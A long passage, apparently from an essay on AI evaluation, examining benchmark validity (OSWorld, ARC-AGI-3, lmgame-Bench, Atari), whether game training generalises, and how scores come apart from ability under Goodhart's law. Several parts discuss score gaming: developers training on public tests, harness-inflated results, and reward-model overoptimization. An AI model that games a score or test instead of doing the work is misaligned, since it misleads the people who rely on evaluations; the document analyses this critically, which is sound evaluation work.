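### Moving a whole index to private tests

The same considerations apply to benchmarks that don't use games. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) said that version 4.2, announced on 4 September, added private test sets and gave held-back tests more weight "to prevent gaming". It also removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy for the best models.

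Version 5, from October 2026, went further, and private tests made up about 60% of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a 15% weight to AA-Briefcase, in which agents work through simulated business projects. Another 5% goes to a test of automated office tasks, for which the company uses 657 tasks held back from the public version.

Changes in rank between versions don't measure how much developers had gamed the old index by training models on its public tests, because the updates also brought in different and more demanding tasks. A model could lose places because it is worse at long business projects, even if its developers had never seen a question from the old index.

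Running each model on public and held-back tasks from the same test would better isolate the effect of familiarity. If the two groups were equally difficult, a model that did well only on the public tasks might have seen them before. The office-automation test may suit this comparison because it has both kinds of task.

The index also shows that material from a private test can leave the organization that runs it. Artificial Analysis grades much of the work in AA-Briefcase with other AI models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For each check, the grading model receives the task instructions, the agent's work and the criterion for passing. Material from the private test therefore reaches models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose newer models the index will rank. Whether it can influence the training of those newer models depends on what the companies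 running the grading models store and how they use it. Artificial Analysis has published its grading prompts and a smaller example set, so outsiders can study the method, but they cannot repeat the private test.

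## Checking whether the score reflects ability elsewhere

A benchmark can keep its tasks secret, score them correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. A designer can check it by asking three questions, each with its own test:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Do the tasks require the ability named? | Try to complete them without it |
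| Do scores agree with other measures of that ability? | Give the same agents both tests and compare the rankings |
| Do scores predict performance on new kinds of work? | Write down predictions, then try the agents on that work |

A benchmark can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, models' scores on a vocabulary quiz might correlate strongly with their scores on mathematics exams because stronger models do better at both, even though the quiz requires no mathematics.

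### Passing without the ability

People often read a score on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop software tasks, as a measure of how well an agent handles windows, menus and buttons. Epoch AI examined whether the tasks require that skill. One reviewer classified all 361 tasks (the original 369 minus eight that involve Google Drive), and a second checked a random sample.

They found that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. One task, for example, is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. An agent can do this with a few lines of code that edit the file, and the result passes because OSWorld's scripts check only the finished spreadsheet. That suits a user who just wants the work done, but a rising score may reflect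 better programming rather than better use of the screen.

About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the agent had to search for a hire car between two dates. The scoring script failed any search not set to noon, although the instructions didn't mention noon. In another, a user complained that the cells of a spreadsheet were too big, and the script accepted any reduction in size, even to 10%, which was unreadable.

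Many other instructions were ambiguous. One was to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it, and the two reviewers disagreed about how clear this was. Epoch AI noted that people had completed 72% of the original tasks, and inferred that ambiguity affected no more than 28%. The true share could be higher, because people can also pass an ambiguous task by guessing what its author meant.

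The best scores were almost 70% at the time of the review and have risen a great deal since. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists the top system at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a category for models without a separate channel for running code. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes them just by saying so. Even if Fable passed all of these and every task that needs little use of the graphical interface, it must have passed about 70% of the rest, assuming Epoch AI's proportions still hold. That would make it fairly good at using ordinary programs through the screen.

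Some of the rise in OSWorld scores may come from changes to the test. Its developers revised most of the instructions in July 2025 and about another 10% after that. If one task in ten is still faulty, differences between scores near 90% mean very little.

The same kind of check works for games. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on six well-known games, including *Sokoban*, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can ruin a level with one bad push. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 1.0 on *Sokoban* from screenshots but 6.0 when the harness also listed the position of every box and wall, so its low first score was mostly a failure to read the picture rather than to plan. GPT-4o scored zero either way, so it must have lacked something else as well.

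Models can also score well by relying on memory instead of the ability a game is meant to test. In the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, models whose answers most resembled transcripts published by fans tended to score higher. Hu and colleagues then hid the names, reworded the text and made the models reason explicitly. After these changes, scores were no longer linked to similarity with the transcripts, and the rankings instead followed separate judgments of how well the models reasoned.

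### Agreement with other tests

Hu and colleagues also compared eight models' results on the games with their results on 20 other benchmarks. The models' ranking in *Sokoban* resembled their ranking on mathematics and coding tests, while their ranking in *Ace Attorney* resembled their ranking on a language test. They then fitted a formula to predict each game's ranking from five kinds of benchmark: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.93 for *Sokoban* and between 0.82 and 0.87 for *Tetris*, *Candy Crush* and *Ace Attorney*, but only 0.30 for *Super Mario Bros.* and 0.25 for *2048*.

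The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the formula has five weights and a constant but was fitted to only eight models. In an ordinary regression of this size, five columns of random numbers would typically produce a correlation of about 0.85. None of the published weights is negative. If the researchers required this, the formula was somewhat less able to fit noise. Predicting the rankings of models left out of the fit would be a much better test.

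The choice of models could also explain the link between *Sokoban* and mathematics. Even with the harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick all scored zero. The five models that scored above zero all reason at length before they answer, which also helps with mathematics and coding. The correlation may therefore reflect little more than the advantage of reasoning models over older types of model. For *2048*, the paper attributes the ranking mainly to mathematics and coding, but its formula gives coding a weight of zero and hardly predicts the ranking.

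A designer should also check which other tests a game's scores correlate with. If a game is meant to measure planning, its scores should correlate more strongly with other planning tests than with vocabulary tests. A game whose scores correlate equally well with every test may only be measuring which models are newer and larger. There would also be little reason to run a game if its results exactly matched those of a mathematics exam.

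### Predicting success from a task's demands

An average score can be a poor guide to performance on a particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on a well-known mathematics exam. A user who knows this average still cannot predict whether the model will solve a given exam problem, even one that is clearly easy or clearly hard.

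Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore rated each question on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other people's minds and knowledge of various fields. A language model did the rating, using written descriptions of each level. According to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses 16 of the scales, they run from 0 to 5 and the rater was GPT-4o. Suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

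The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. For each demand, they plotted how often each model succeeded at each level and used the curve to estimate the model's ability. In one of their examples, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure because the second ability is lower than the second demand. Comparing the totals would wrongly suggest success, since the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to 5.

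Zhou and colleagues trained a program on the demand ratings and the models' results to predict success on individual questions. It predicted better than programs that worked directly from the text. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not trained on, which is the kind of evidence needed to answer the third question.

The ratings also help answer the first question. Many of the benchmarks required abilities their designers had not named, or covered too narrow a range of the ability they had named. Some were hard only because they combined many easy steps. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although no single addition is harder.

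Accumulated slips of this kind may partly explain the low scores on long office tasks. The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes, whereas Epoch AI puts the median for OSWorld 2.0 at about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in the newer test. A 90% score on the short tasks would probably have greatly overstated an agent's chance of finishing an afternoon's work.

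Demand ratings are harder to apply to games than to the written questions Zhou and colleagues used. The demands of a written question are fixed in advance, but an agent's own moves change what a game requires of it next. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this problem by comparing four models' results with 40 structural features of games from General Game Playing. The models had to work out legal moves and later positions from the rules, so the study covers one part of playing a game but doesn't test whether models can discover the rules.

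To find out whether a game score predicts performance on other work, a researcher could take several agents with similar scores on a general index, such as Epoch AI's, rank them by game score, and give them all an unfamiliar job. If the agents with higher game scores also did the job better, the game scores would provide information that the index doesn't. Including a few much weaker agents would spoil the test, because they would probably do badly at both the games and the job.

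### What GPT-6 Astra's score means

At Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later say artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created around then. He added, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived with Astra. Vice's *GPT-6 Astra Can Build Video Games Fast, but They Look Awfully Familiar* reported that Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia processors. Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

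Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 "a meaningful step change", but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed goals and are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect), so success at them cannot establish that a system could learn any skill a person can. ARC Prize had already said when it released the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

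ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, but it had to revise that view after Astra, using the Provider Adapter harness, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. It now says the expectation holds only for brute-force methods.

Astra's low action counts could mean that it learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. But an agent can also make up for limited experience with a great deal of reasoning, which isn't included in the action count, so the count may capture less of human learning than ARC Prize had believed. Other evidence is needed to tell which explanation is right.

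Astra's notes suggest that it worked out the rules. In the game s5i5, it recorded the lengths of the moving parts and the positions of the controls, then planned the order in which to extend and retract the parts. In another game, it kept track of the turn, its position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything. An agent pressing buttons at random or replaying stored moves would have no use for such notes. ARC-AGI-3 therefore does well on the first of the three questions.

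It is less clear whether ARC-AGI-3 scores agree with other measures. On ARC Prize's official test, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, while Astra scored 62.7% with the less favourable of its two harnesses. Yet Live Science reported that the two models tied at 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. That figure evidently comes from an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 on 7 September and announced that Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied for first place at 53. Whether ARC-AGI-3 agrees with a general index about Astra therefore depends partly on which tasks the index includes at the time.

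The results for practical work are mixed too. On GDPval-AA v2, a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier position. It also did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. OpenAI's figures, however, showed Astra ahead of Sol by 10% to 20% in several specialised fields. The independent results and OpenAI's largely cover different tests, so both may well be right, although Live Science wrote that they contradict each other.

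Astra's fall on office tasks counts against Brockman's suggestion, at least as far as the suggestion rests on the ARC-AGI-3 score. If an enormous gain in the games reflected an equally large gain in general ability, Astra should not have fallen behind its predecessor on several kinds of ordinary work. The fall doesn't show that ARC-AGI-3 fails to measure how well an agent learns unfamiliar games, because office work may depend more on knowledge and on careful handling of documents.

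### A hundred commercial games

Julian Togelius and colleagues have proposed a much broader test. An agent would have to win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without having trained on them and with no more playing time than a person needs. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary from Togelius's university, puts that time at perhaps tens of hours per game. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their paper as saying that researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this.

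They see a different obstacle for each of the main methods:

- Agents trained by reinforcement learning tend to master the exact game they practised, and a change of colours or positions can defeat them.
- Planning programs need a fast, accurate copy of the game in which to try out moves, and most modern games do not provide one.
- Language models learn mainly from text and have seen few records of play, so their successes at famous games often depend on a harness written for the game.

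People also come to a new game with years of experience of objects and other people, and designers build games around what they can expect players to know.

Popular Science reports that one kind of reinforcement-learning agent may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while a person usually masters even new mechanics in under ten hours. The agent takes only about four times as long, but it presses about 30 keys a second, far more than a person would, so the gap in the number of actions is much larger. A fair version of the challenge should therefore limit actions as well as time.

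Some of the evidence behind Togelius's pessimism about language models is now old. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he summed up their results on an updated version of his group's game benchmark: "They absolutely suck. All of them." The update was apparently *GVGAI-LLM* (August 2025). It ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 540 levels of 118 games, and the model failed most of them. It then tested a wider group of nine models on only six of the games.

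Astra finished nearly everything in 55 hidden games, with a harness that contained no advice about them. That result doesn't fit the paper's statement, also quoted in Popular Science, that when a language model faces an unseen game, "the result is almost certain failure". However, the games in ARC-AGI-3 take people only minutes and wait for the player to move, while many commercial games run in real time and take many hours to finish.

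According to NYU Tandon's summary, an AI that cannot handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. Language models give some reason to doubt this, since they became useful for programming while they were still poor at games. Togelius and colleagues reply that programming is rather like a game, with clear rules and quick feedback, and that models have trained on it extensively. This explains the exception, but failure at games still did not predict failure at one of the most valuable kinds of work.

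The challenge would also be hard to score. In *Red Dead Redemption*, a western that Popular Science uses as an example, each mission has a clear end, but it is less obvious what counts as winning the whole game. New releases would be a better choice than the most popular games, because people write most about popular games and a language model's training data probably includes guides to many of them.

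More recent tests cover only parts of the challenge. PlayerBench, the benchmark used in the November 2026 paper *Game2Player*, has 287 tasks from 43 games that its designers thought people would choose to play. Each attempt lasts at most ten minutes, and the designers rejected games whose goals take much longer and cannot be divided into shorter tasks. In racing games, programs that coding agents had written in advance for each game averaged 100% progress, while the best of four models that played directly from the screen averaged 18.2%. In rhythm games the figures were 80.0% and 33.1%. Models that play directly still seem to struggle when timing matters, and a program written beforehand does not show that an agent can learn a new game as quickly as a person.

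Google DeepMind (2026), which develops the game-playing agent SIMA 2 with commercial studios, was still describing in August what a general gaming agent "could" do. The programmer vjeux has offered $10,000 for an AI that can beat a single Steam game, *Gambonanza*, without prior knowledge of it. He finished the game in about two hours on his first attempt. None of these tests gives current models tens of hours with each of a hundred full-length games, so Togelius's challenge remains unsolved and nobody has shown how badly the newest models would do at it.

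## Training on the score: the argument and its record

Developers can use a benchmark score as a reward as well as a measurement. If a computer can calculate the score after every attempt, it can also run millions of attempts and keep whatever changes to the agent raise the score. Some researchers have hoped to produce general ability in this way. The argument has four premises:

1. A computer can calculate a score that measures general ability.
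2. Search and learning can raise any such score.
3. Raising the score raises the ability.
4. The ability carries over to tasks outside the benchmark.

One can accept some of these and reject others. The program that replays human moves on ARC-AGI-3's public games has a perfect score but cannot solve a new game. An agent might also become much better at unfamiliar coloured-grid puzzles without improving at bookkeeping.

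### Where the argument comes from

Much of the argument appears in a list of technical goals that OpenAI (2016) published that June, six months before it released Universe. In it, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk planned a "living metric" of how successfully an agent does what its user wants "in a wide range of environments". The metric would combine games, robotics and language tasks, all using the same format for observations and actions so that a single agent could attempt everything. One goal was to train an agent able to solve any game in the metric's first version. They also said they had chosen projects with the potential to improve performance on the metric significantly.

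Their wording is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, but it adds the user's intention. A game's score reflects a user's goal only if someone has translated that goal into points, which is easy for "win at Pong" and hard for "tidy up my accounts".

The tasks would come from Gym, OpenAI's collection of environments for testing learning algorithms. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper that introduced the collection, was more cautious about scores. In image recognition, researchers can hide the correct answers from contestants, but the equivalent for agents is to run everyone's code on unseen environments, which the paper considered too expensive. Without a hidden test, it warned, someone has to check that an algorithm has not overfitted, for instance because its developers tuned its settings on the same problems. The paper had already identified, then, a way the planned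 metric could rise without any gain in ability.

The hope that Universe would repeat the success of ImageNet fits the same argument. In ImageNet's annual contest, the winner's error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015. There is also good evidence that this progress carried over to other sets of images. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) tested 16 networks on 12 such sets. The networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on the other sets, with a correlation of 0.96 or 0.99 depending on how the researchers adapted them. But all of those tests involved sorting images into categories. For games to support a claim about general ability, progress on them would have to carry over to much less similar tasks.

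In July 2025, Jason Wei, known for his work on step-by-step reasoning in language models, gave the argument a newer basis in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. He observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Other tasks are harder to check than to do, such as writing an essay, where checking every fact can take longer than the writing. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

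NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese commentary on the essay, lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification:

- there is an objectively right answer;
- a check takes only seconds;
- a computer can check many attempts at once;
- the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the attempt;
- the reward is graded, so that it can rank several attempts from worse to better.

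People can also make a task easier to check by preparing aids in advance, such as an answer key or a thorough set of software tests.

These conditions help explain why Universe failed. Its real-time games made checks slow, its misread scores weakened the link between reward and quality, and its browser tasks gave a beginner almost no graded reward. *World of Bits*, OpenAI's 2017 paper on those tasks, found a large gap between the performance of agents and people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*. Universe's scores were computable, but the learning methods of the time could not raise most of them. The claim that search and learning can raise *any* such score is therefore too strong unless it allows for better methods, which may take years to develop.

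Wei's law concerns only the task being checked, so it would predict excellent sudoku players but gives no reason to expect them to be good at anything else.

Shunyu Yao, a researcher who has worked on language-model agents, went further in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He wrote that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", because a single recipe built on language and reasoning now works for software, mathematics, creative writing and operating a computer. He concluded that "evaluation becomes more important than training", since the recipe will keep raising scores on whatever tests researchers choose. He also pointed out that AI had beaten people at chess, Go and many exams with little visible effect on the economy. He explained this by the differences between tests and work. In most tests, an agent has to finish without talking to the user and begins each task with no memory of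 the last one, while an employee can ask questions and gets to know the job.

Yao therefore accepts that training can raise scores, but doubts that the usual scores measure the right thing. Some evaluators have responded by giving up automatic scoring for part of their work. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* welcomes CRUX, a group of researchers who test AI in real settings "where success cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded". In an early example of human grading, officials at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI systems' solutions. If only people can judge the most useful abilities, the argument's first premise is false, or at least the argument becomes much more expensive to put into practice.

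### Fifty-seven Atari games

The Atari suite meets Wei's conditions well. The emulator reads the score from memory without error, runs faster than real time and can play many copies of a game at once. So if training can raise scores on any set of games, it should be able to do so on this one.

DeepMind published its first results on the suite in 2013. Its agent learned seven games, beating earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. The better-known version, DQN, followed in 2015 in Mnih and colleagues' *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which applied one learning algorithm, with the same settings, to 49 games. DQN reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. It scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player earns no points until they cross a room full of hazards and reach a key. Nearly all early attempts score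 zero, so this is again a problem of ungraded reward.

Agent57, which DeepMind published in 2020, was the first system to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. It received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which made it explore even when the game awarded no points. During training, it also adjusted how much to explore and how far ahead to look.

The amount of play behind these results varies enormously:

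| System | Games | Result | Play per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 49 | Over 75% of the human score on 29 | About 38 days |
| Agent57 (2020) | 57 | Above the human baseline on all | Up to about 42 years |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 26 | 109% of the human score on the median game | 2 hours |
| MEME (2022) | 57 | Above the human baseline on all | Up to about 75 days |

*Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (Kapturowski and colleagues, 2022) reports that Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the human baseline in every game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 42 years of continuous play. MEME, the DeepMind agent presented in the same paper, needed about 390 million frames. The human tester had practised each game for around two hours.

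These results strongly support the premise that learning can raise a score. Within seven years, researchers had beaten the human baseline even on the games where DQN had fallen short, and two years later they had cut the necessary play by a factor of about 200. EfficientZero had the same practice time as the tester, though its median score doesn't reflect the games on which it did badly.

Whether the agents gained general ability depends on what the term means. An agent is more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition if it earns more reward in more environments, other things being equal. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently an agent learns, so an agent that needs decades to learn what a person learns in an afternoon has shown very little of it, whatever it scores. Up to 2020, Atari agents mostly improved in skill, and only the later systems became much more efficient at learning.

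Another difficulty is that no single agent played all 57 games. Agent57 trained a separate network for each, and Luo and colleagues treat strong play in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements. The learning procedure, rather than any one agent, became more general between 2013 and 2020. People improved it by studying the same public games year after year, much as the car-racing competitors had improved their entries. OpenAI's 2016 goal of one agent for every game remained unmet.

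The trained agents also coped poorly with small changes to a game. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained a standard agent on *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and then moved the paddle slightly higher up the screen. Someone who understood the game would hardly notice, but the agent played far worse. Training on the score had given it a skill closely tied to one arrangement of the screen, so a higher Atari score is weak evidence of the wider ability that the argument depends on.

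### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case for the argument, because its designers built it to resist preparation and gave it hidden games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) appeared on 25 March. The best official scores on the semi-private games have since risen as follows, with three models from the months in between:

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
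| Between March and July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Between March and July | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Between March and July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |

For the first few months, newer models did not reliably do better than older ones. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6. Almost all of the rise came in the summer, and the score more than doubled in the 41 days between Opus 5 and Astra.

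The early scores are not quite comparable with the later ones. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize rewrote the default instructions around the time it tested Opus 4.8, inviting the model to carry notes from turn to turn. Since the harness discards a model's private reasoning, keeping such notes could raise a model's score a lot. The new wording may explain part of the first small increase, but it can hardly explain the difference between Opus 5 and Astra, which both came after the change.

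Astra's 99.9% does not belong in this table because it comes from the Provider Adapter harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch, so readers should treat secondary figures from launch day with more caution than the two headline scores. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's next model was the first to reach 100%, although users were complaining of faults. That score could be added to the table only if it came from the Standard harness and the semi-private games. If it came from the Provider Adapter, it would be a 0.1-point improvement on Astra's 99.9%.

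The official score rose very quickly, but the record doesn't show that anyone trained on it. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, as one researcher suspected after comparing Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 and Witness, or the models may have improved for other reasons. Only the public games, where developers can see their scores and try again, provide direct evidence of what search can do.

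In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema. It has the model first decide which parts of the picture are objects and what to track. The model then writes the game's rules as a program, compares the program's predictions with what happened, and plans its moves inside the program. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% with the official harness to 95.35%, without any retraining of the model.

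ARC Prize has not verified this result, and the way Zeng and colleagues calculated it makes it look better than a single run would. They first ran Sol at a lower reasoning setting, then reran any game that scored below 80 at the maximum setting and kept the higher score. This raises the expected score even when the second attempt is no better on average. For example, an agent with an even chance of scoring 100 or 0 on a game averages 50 over single runs, but 75 if it retries after every failure and keeps the better score. The method also requires seeing the score before deciding whether to retry, which is not possible in an official test on hidden games. Still, luck of this kind is unlikely to account for most of a rise from 13% to 95%.

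How far such gains extend to hidden games is less clear. ARC Prize reported that the developer of forge, one of the three winning entries in its June contest, said results on the public games had not been a reliable guide to the leaderboard. A developer could therefore keep raising a public score without doing better on the hidden games.

The final results of the 2026 contest will be a more useful check because they come from the fully private games. ARC Prize closed submissions on 2 November and scheduled the results for 4 December. Entries run without internet access, so they cannot use models such as GPT or Claude, and competitors must publish their code before they receive official private scores. The results will show what openly available models can do on limited hardware and should be kept separate from the commercial models' scores.

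The previous contest gives an idea of how much effort goes into raising such a score. According to Chollet and colleagues, 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions in 2025, or about ten each. The best scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Less than nine months later, ARC Prize scored Opus 5 at 90.4% on that benchmark's semi-private set. The two systems had different budgets and puzzles, so the gap doesn't measure progress over those months. But it fits the pattern of the ARC benchmarks. Each was hard for AI when it came out, but better systems did well on it within a few years.

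### Does training on games help with anything else?

To test whether ability carries over, researchers have to train an agent on some games, then compare it on other tasks with an agent without that training. Several groups have done this since 2024. Their results are encouraging for tasks that resemble the training games but much harder to interpret for less similar ones.

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (SIMA Team, 2024), which describes DeepMind's first SIMA agent, has one of the cleaner experimental designs. The agent saw the screen of a three-dimensional game, received an instruction such as "climb the ladder", and used a keyboard and mouse. A version trained on nine games did better than specialists that had each trained on a single game. On average, versions trained on all the games but one did nearly as well on the game they had missed as the specialist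 for that game. Another version, which had no language training and received no instructions, moved about plausibly but aimlessly, so the other agents were following their instructions.

These agents had clearly learned something that carried over from game to game. But they learned by imitating recordings of people, not by raising a score. The tasks were also short, mostly things a player can do in about ten seconds, and walking, turning and opening menus work much the same way in many three-dimensional games.

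SIMA 2, from November 2025, is an agent built around Google's Gemini model. It did considerably better than its predecessor in two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and a research version of *Minecraft*. Because DeepMind had changed both the model and the training, it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from practice at games. Gemini had already learned a great deal about survival games from text. In another experiment, SIMA 2 improved by attempting tasks that Gemini suggested and scored. This is closer to training on a score, though the score was another model's estimate of how well the agent had done.

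DeepMind also tested Gemini's general reasoning after the game training and reported that the agent retained it. This is a good engineering result, since training a model on one thing often makes it worse at others. But it is rather weak support for the argument that practice at games builds general ability. If the argument were right, one would hope to see the reasoning improve.

In the study behind lmgame-Bench, the set of six well-known games, Hu and colleagues tested a score-driven method more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on a simplified version of either *Sokoban* or *Tetris*. The model improved on games it had not practised and on planning tasks outside the benchmark, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. Training on one game's score therefore produced some ability elsewhere, but pushing boxes and stacking blocks require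 much the same kind of planning, and a small model that starts from a low level has plenty of room to improve.

The boldest claims come from work in which a model plays against copies of itself. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player holds one card and decides whether to bet. Although the training contained no mathematics problems, the model afterwards did 8.6% better on mathematics tests and 8.4% better on tests of general reasoning. It gained more than a copy trained on 25,000 examples of expert play, so the benefit did not come only from seeing expert play. The researchers found the same habits in its poker and its mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating the average value of a choice.

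This result supports the argument because performance improved both on a tiny card game, which a computer can score, and on tasks that look nothing like cards. Practice on visual games has produced similar findings. *Play to Generalize* (Xie et al., 2025) trained an image-reading model on simple games such as *Snake*, and the model improved on mathematics questions with pictures although its training had included no equations or worked solutions.

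However, a serious alternative explanation is that training can raise a model's score by making it rely more on habits it already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but rewarded it at random. Its score on a set of 500 problems still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. The model could not have learned mathematics from random rewards. Training had apparently made it reason more often by writing out computer code, as it already tended to do. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from the same training.

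The small models in all three game studies also belong to the Qwen family, so some of their gains in mathematics may come from reinforcement learning of almost any kind, with the games contributing little. A later version of *SPIRAL* reports gains of up to 10% on four models, including Llama as well as Qwen, which partly addresses this concern. A control group that played the same poker hands for random rewards would make the evidence more convincing. If those models improved as much in mathematics, the gains would not be due to anything the models learned about mathematics from poker.

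The gains also shrink when the model is already good at reasoning. Liu and colleagues' method improved a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by an average of 2.0%. This matters because the argument's supporters hope to improve the best systems, not only help weak ones catch up.

Results from the largest commercial models cannot settle the question, because nobody outside the companies knows how much each model was trained on games. They do show that a model can do well on some kinds of problem and badly on others. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. Yet with ARC Prize's official harness, no leading model got past the first level of the ARC-AGI-3 game cd82. Sol solved all six levels of the game once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning, so the harness explains part of the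 contrast.

Astra shows the opposite pattern, with record scores on ARC-AGI-3 but weaker results elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored only 41.4% on a test of business workflows, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. On RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Astra scored 29.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, more than double the 27.6% of Fable 5.1. Astra's low score there is somewhat surprising, because controlling a robot requires exploring, predicting and planning, much as ARC-AGI-3 does. Perhaps RoboDojo depends mainly on judging distances and movements, which a game on a 64 by 64 grid hardly tests.

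## How a rising score comes apart from ability

The case for training on a score depends on the agent becoming more able as its score rises. The best-known reason to doubt this is Goodhart's law. In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote a broader version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

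A benchmark score is a proxy, something people measure in place of the ability they care about. It may track that ability well until developers start using it to choose and train agents.

Goodhart's law doesn't explain how a measure fails, and different failures need different repairs. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms. The agents chosen for their high scores may have been lucky (regressional), or the score may have reached a range where it no longer tracks ability (extremal). Somebody may have raised the score in a way that doesn't improve the ability (causal), or an agent with different aims may be working against the scorer (adversarial). A single case often involves several of these forms.

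### Choosing the lucky agent

Suppose each agent's score is its ability plus an error, which might come from a lucky guess or from games that happen to suit it. The agents with the highest scores will tend to be both able and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for separating the two. If the error averages zero, it is

expected ability = average ability + (score − average score) × V(ability) ÷ (V(ability) + V(error)).

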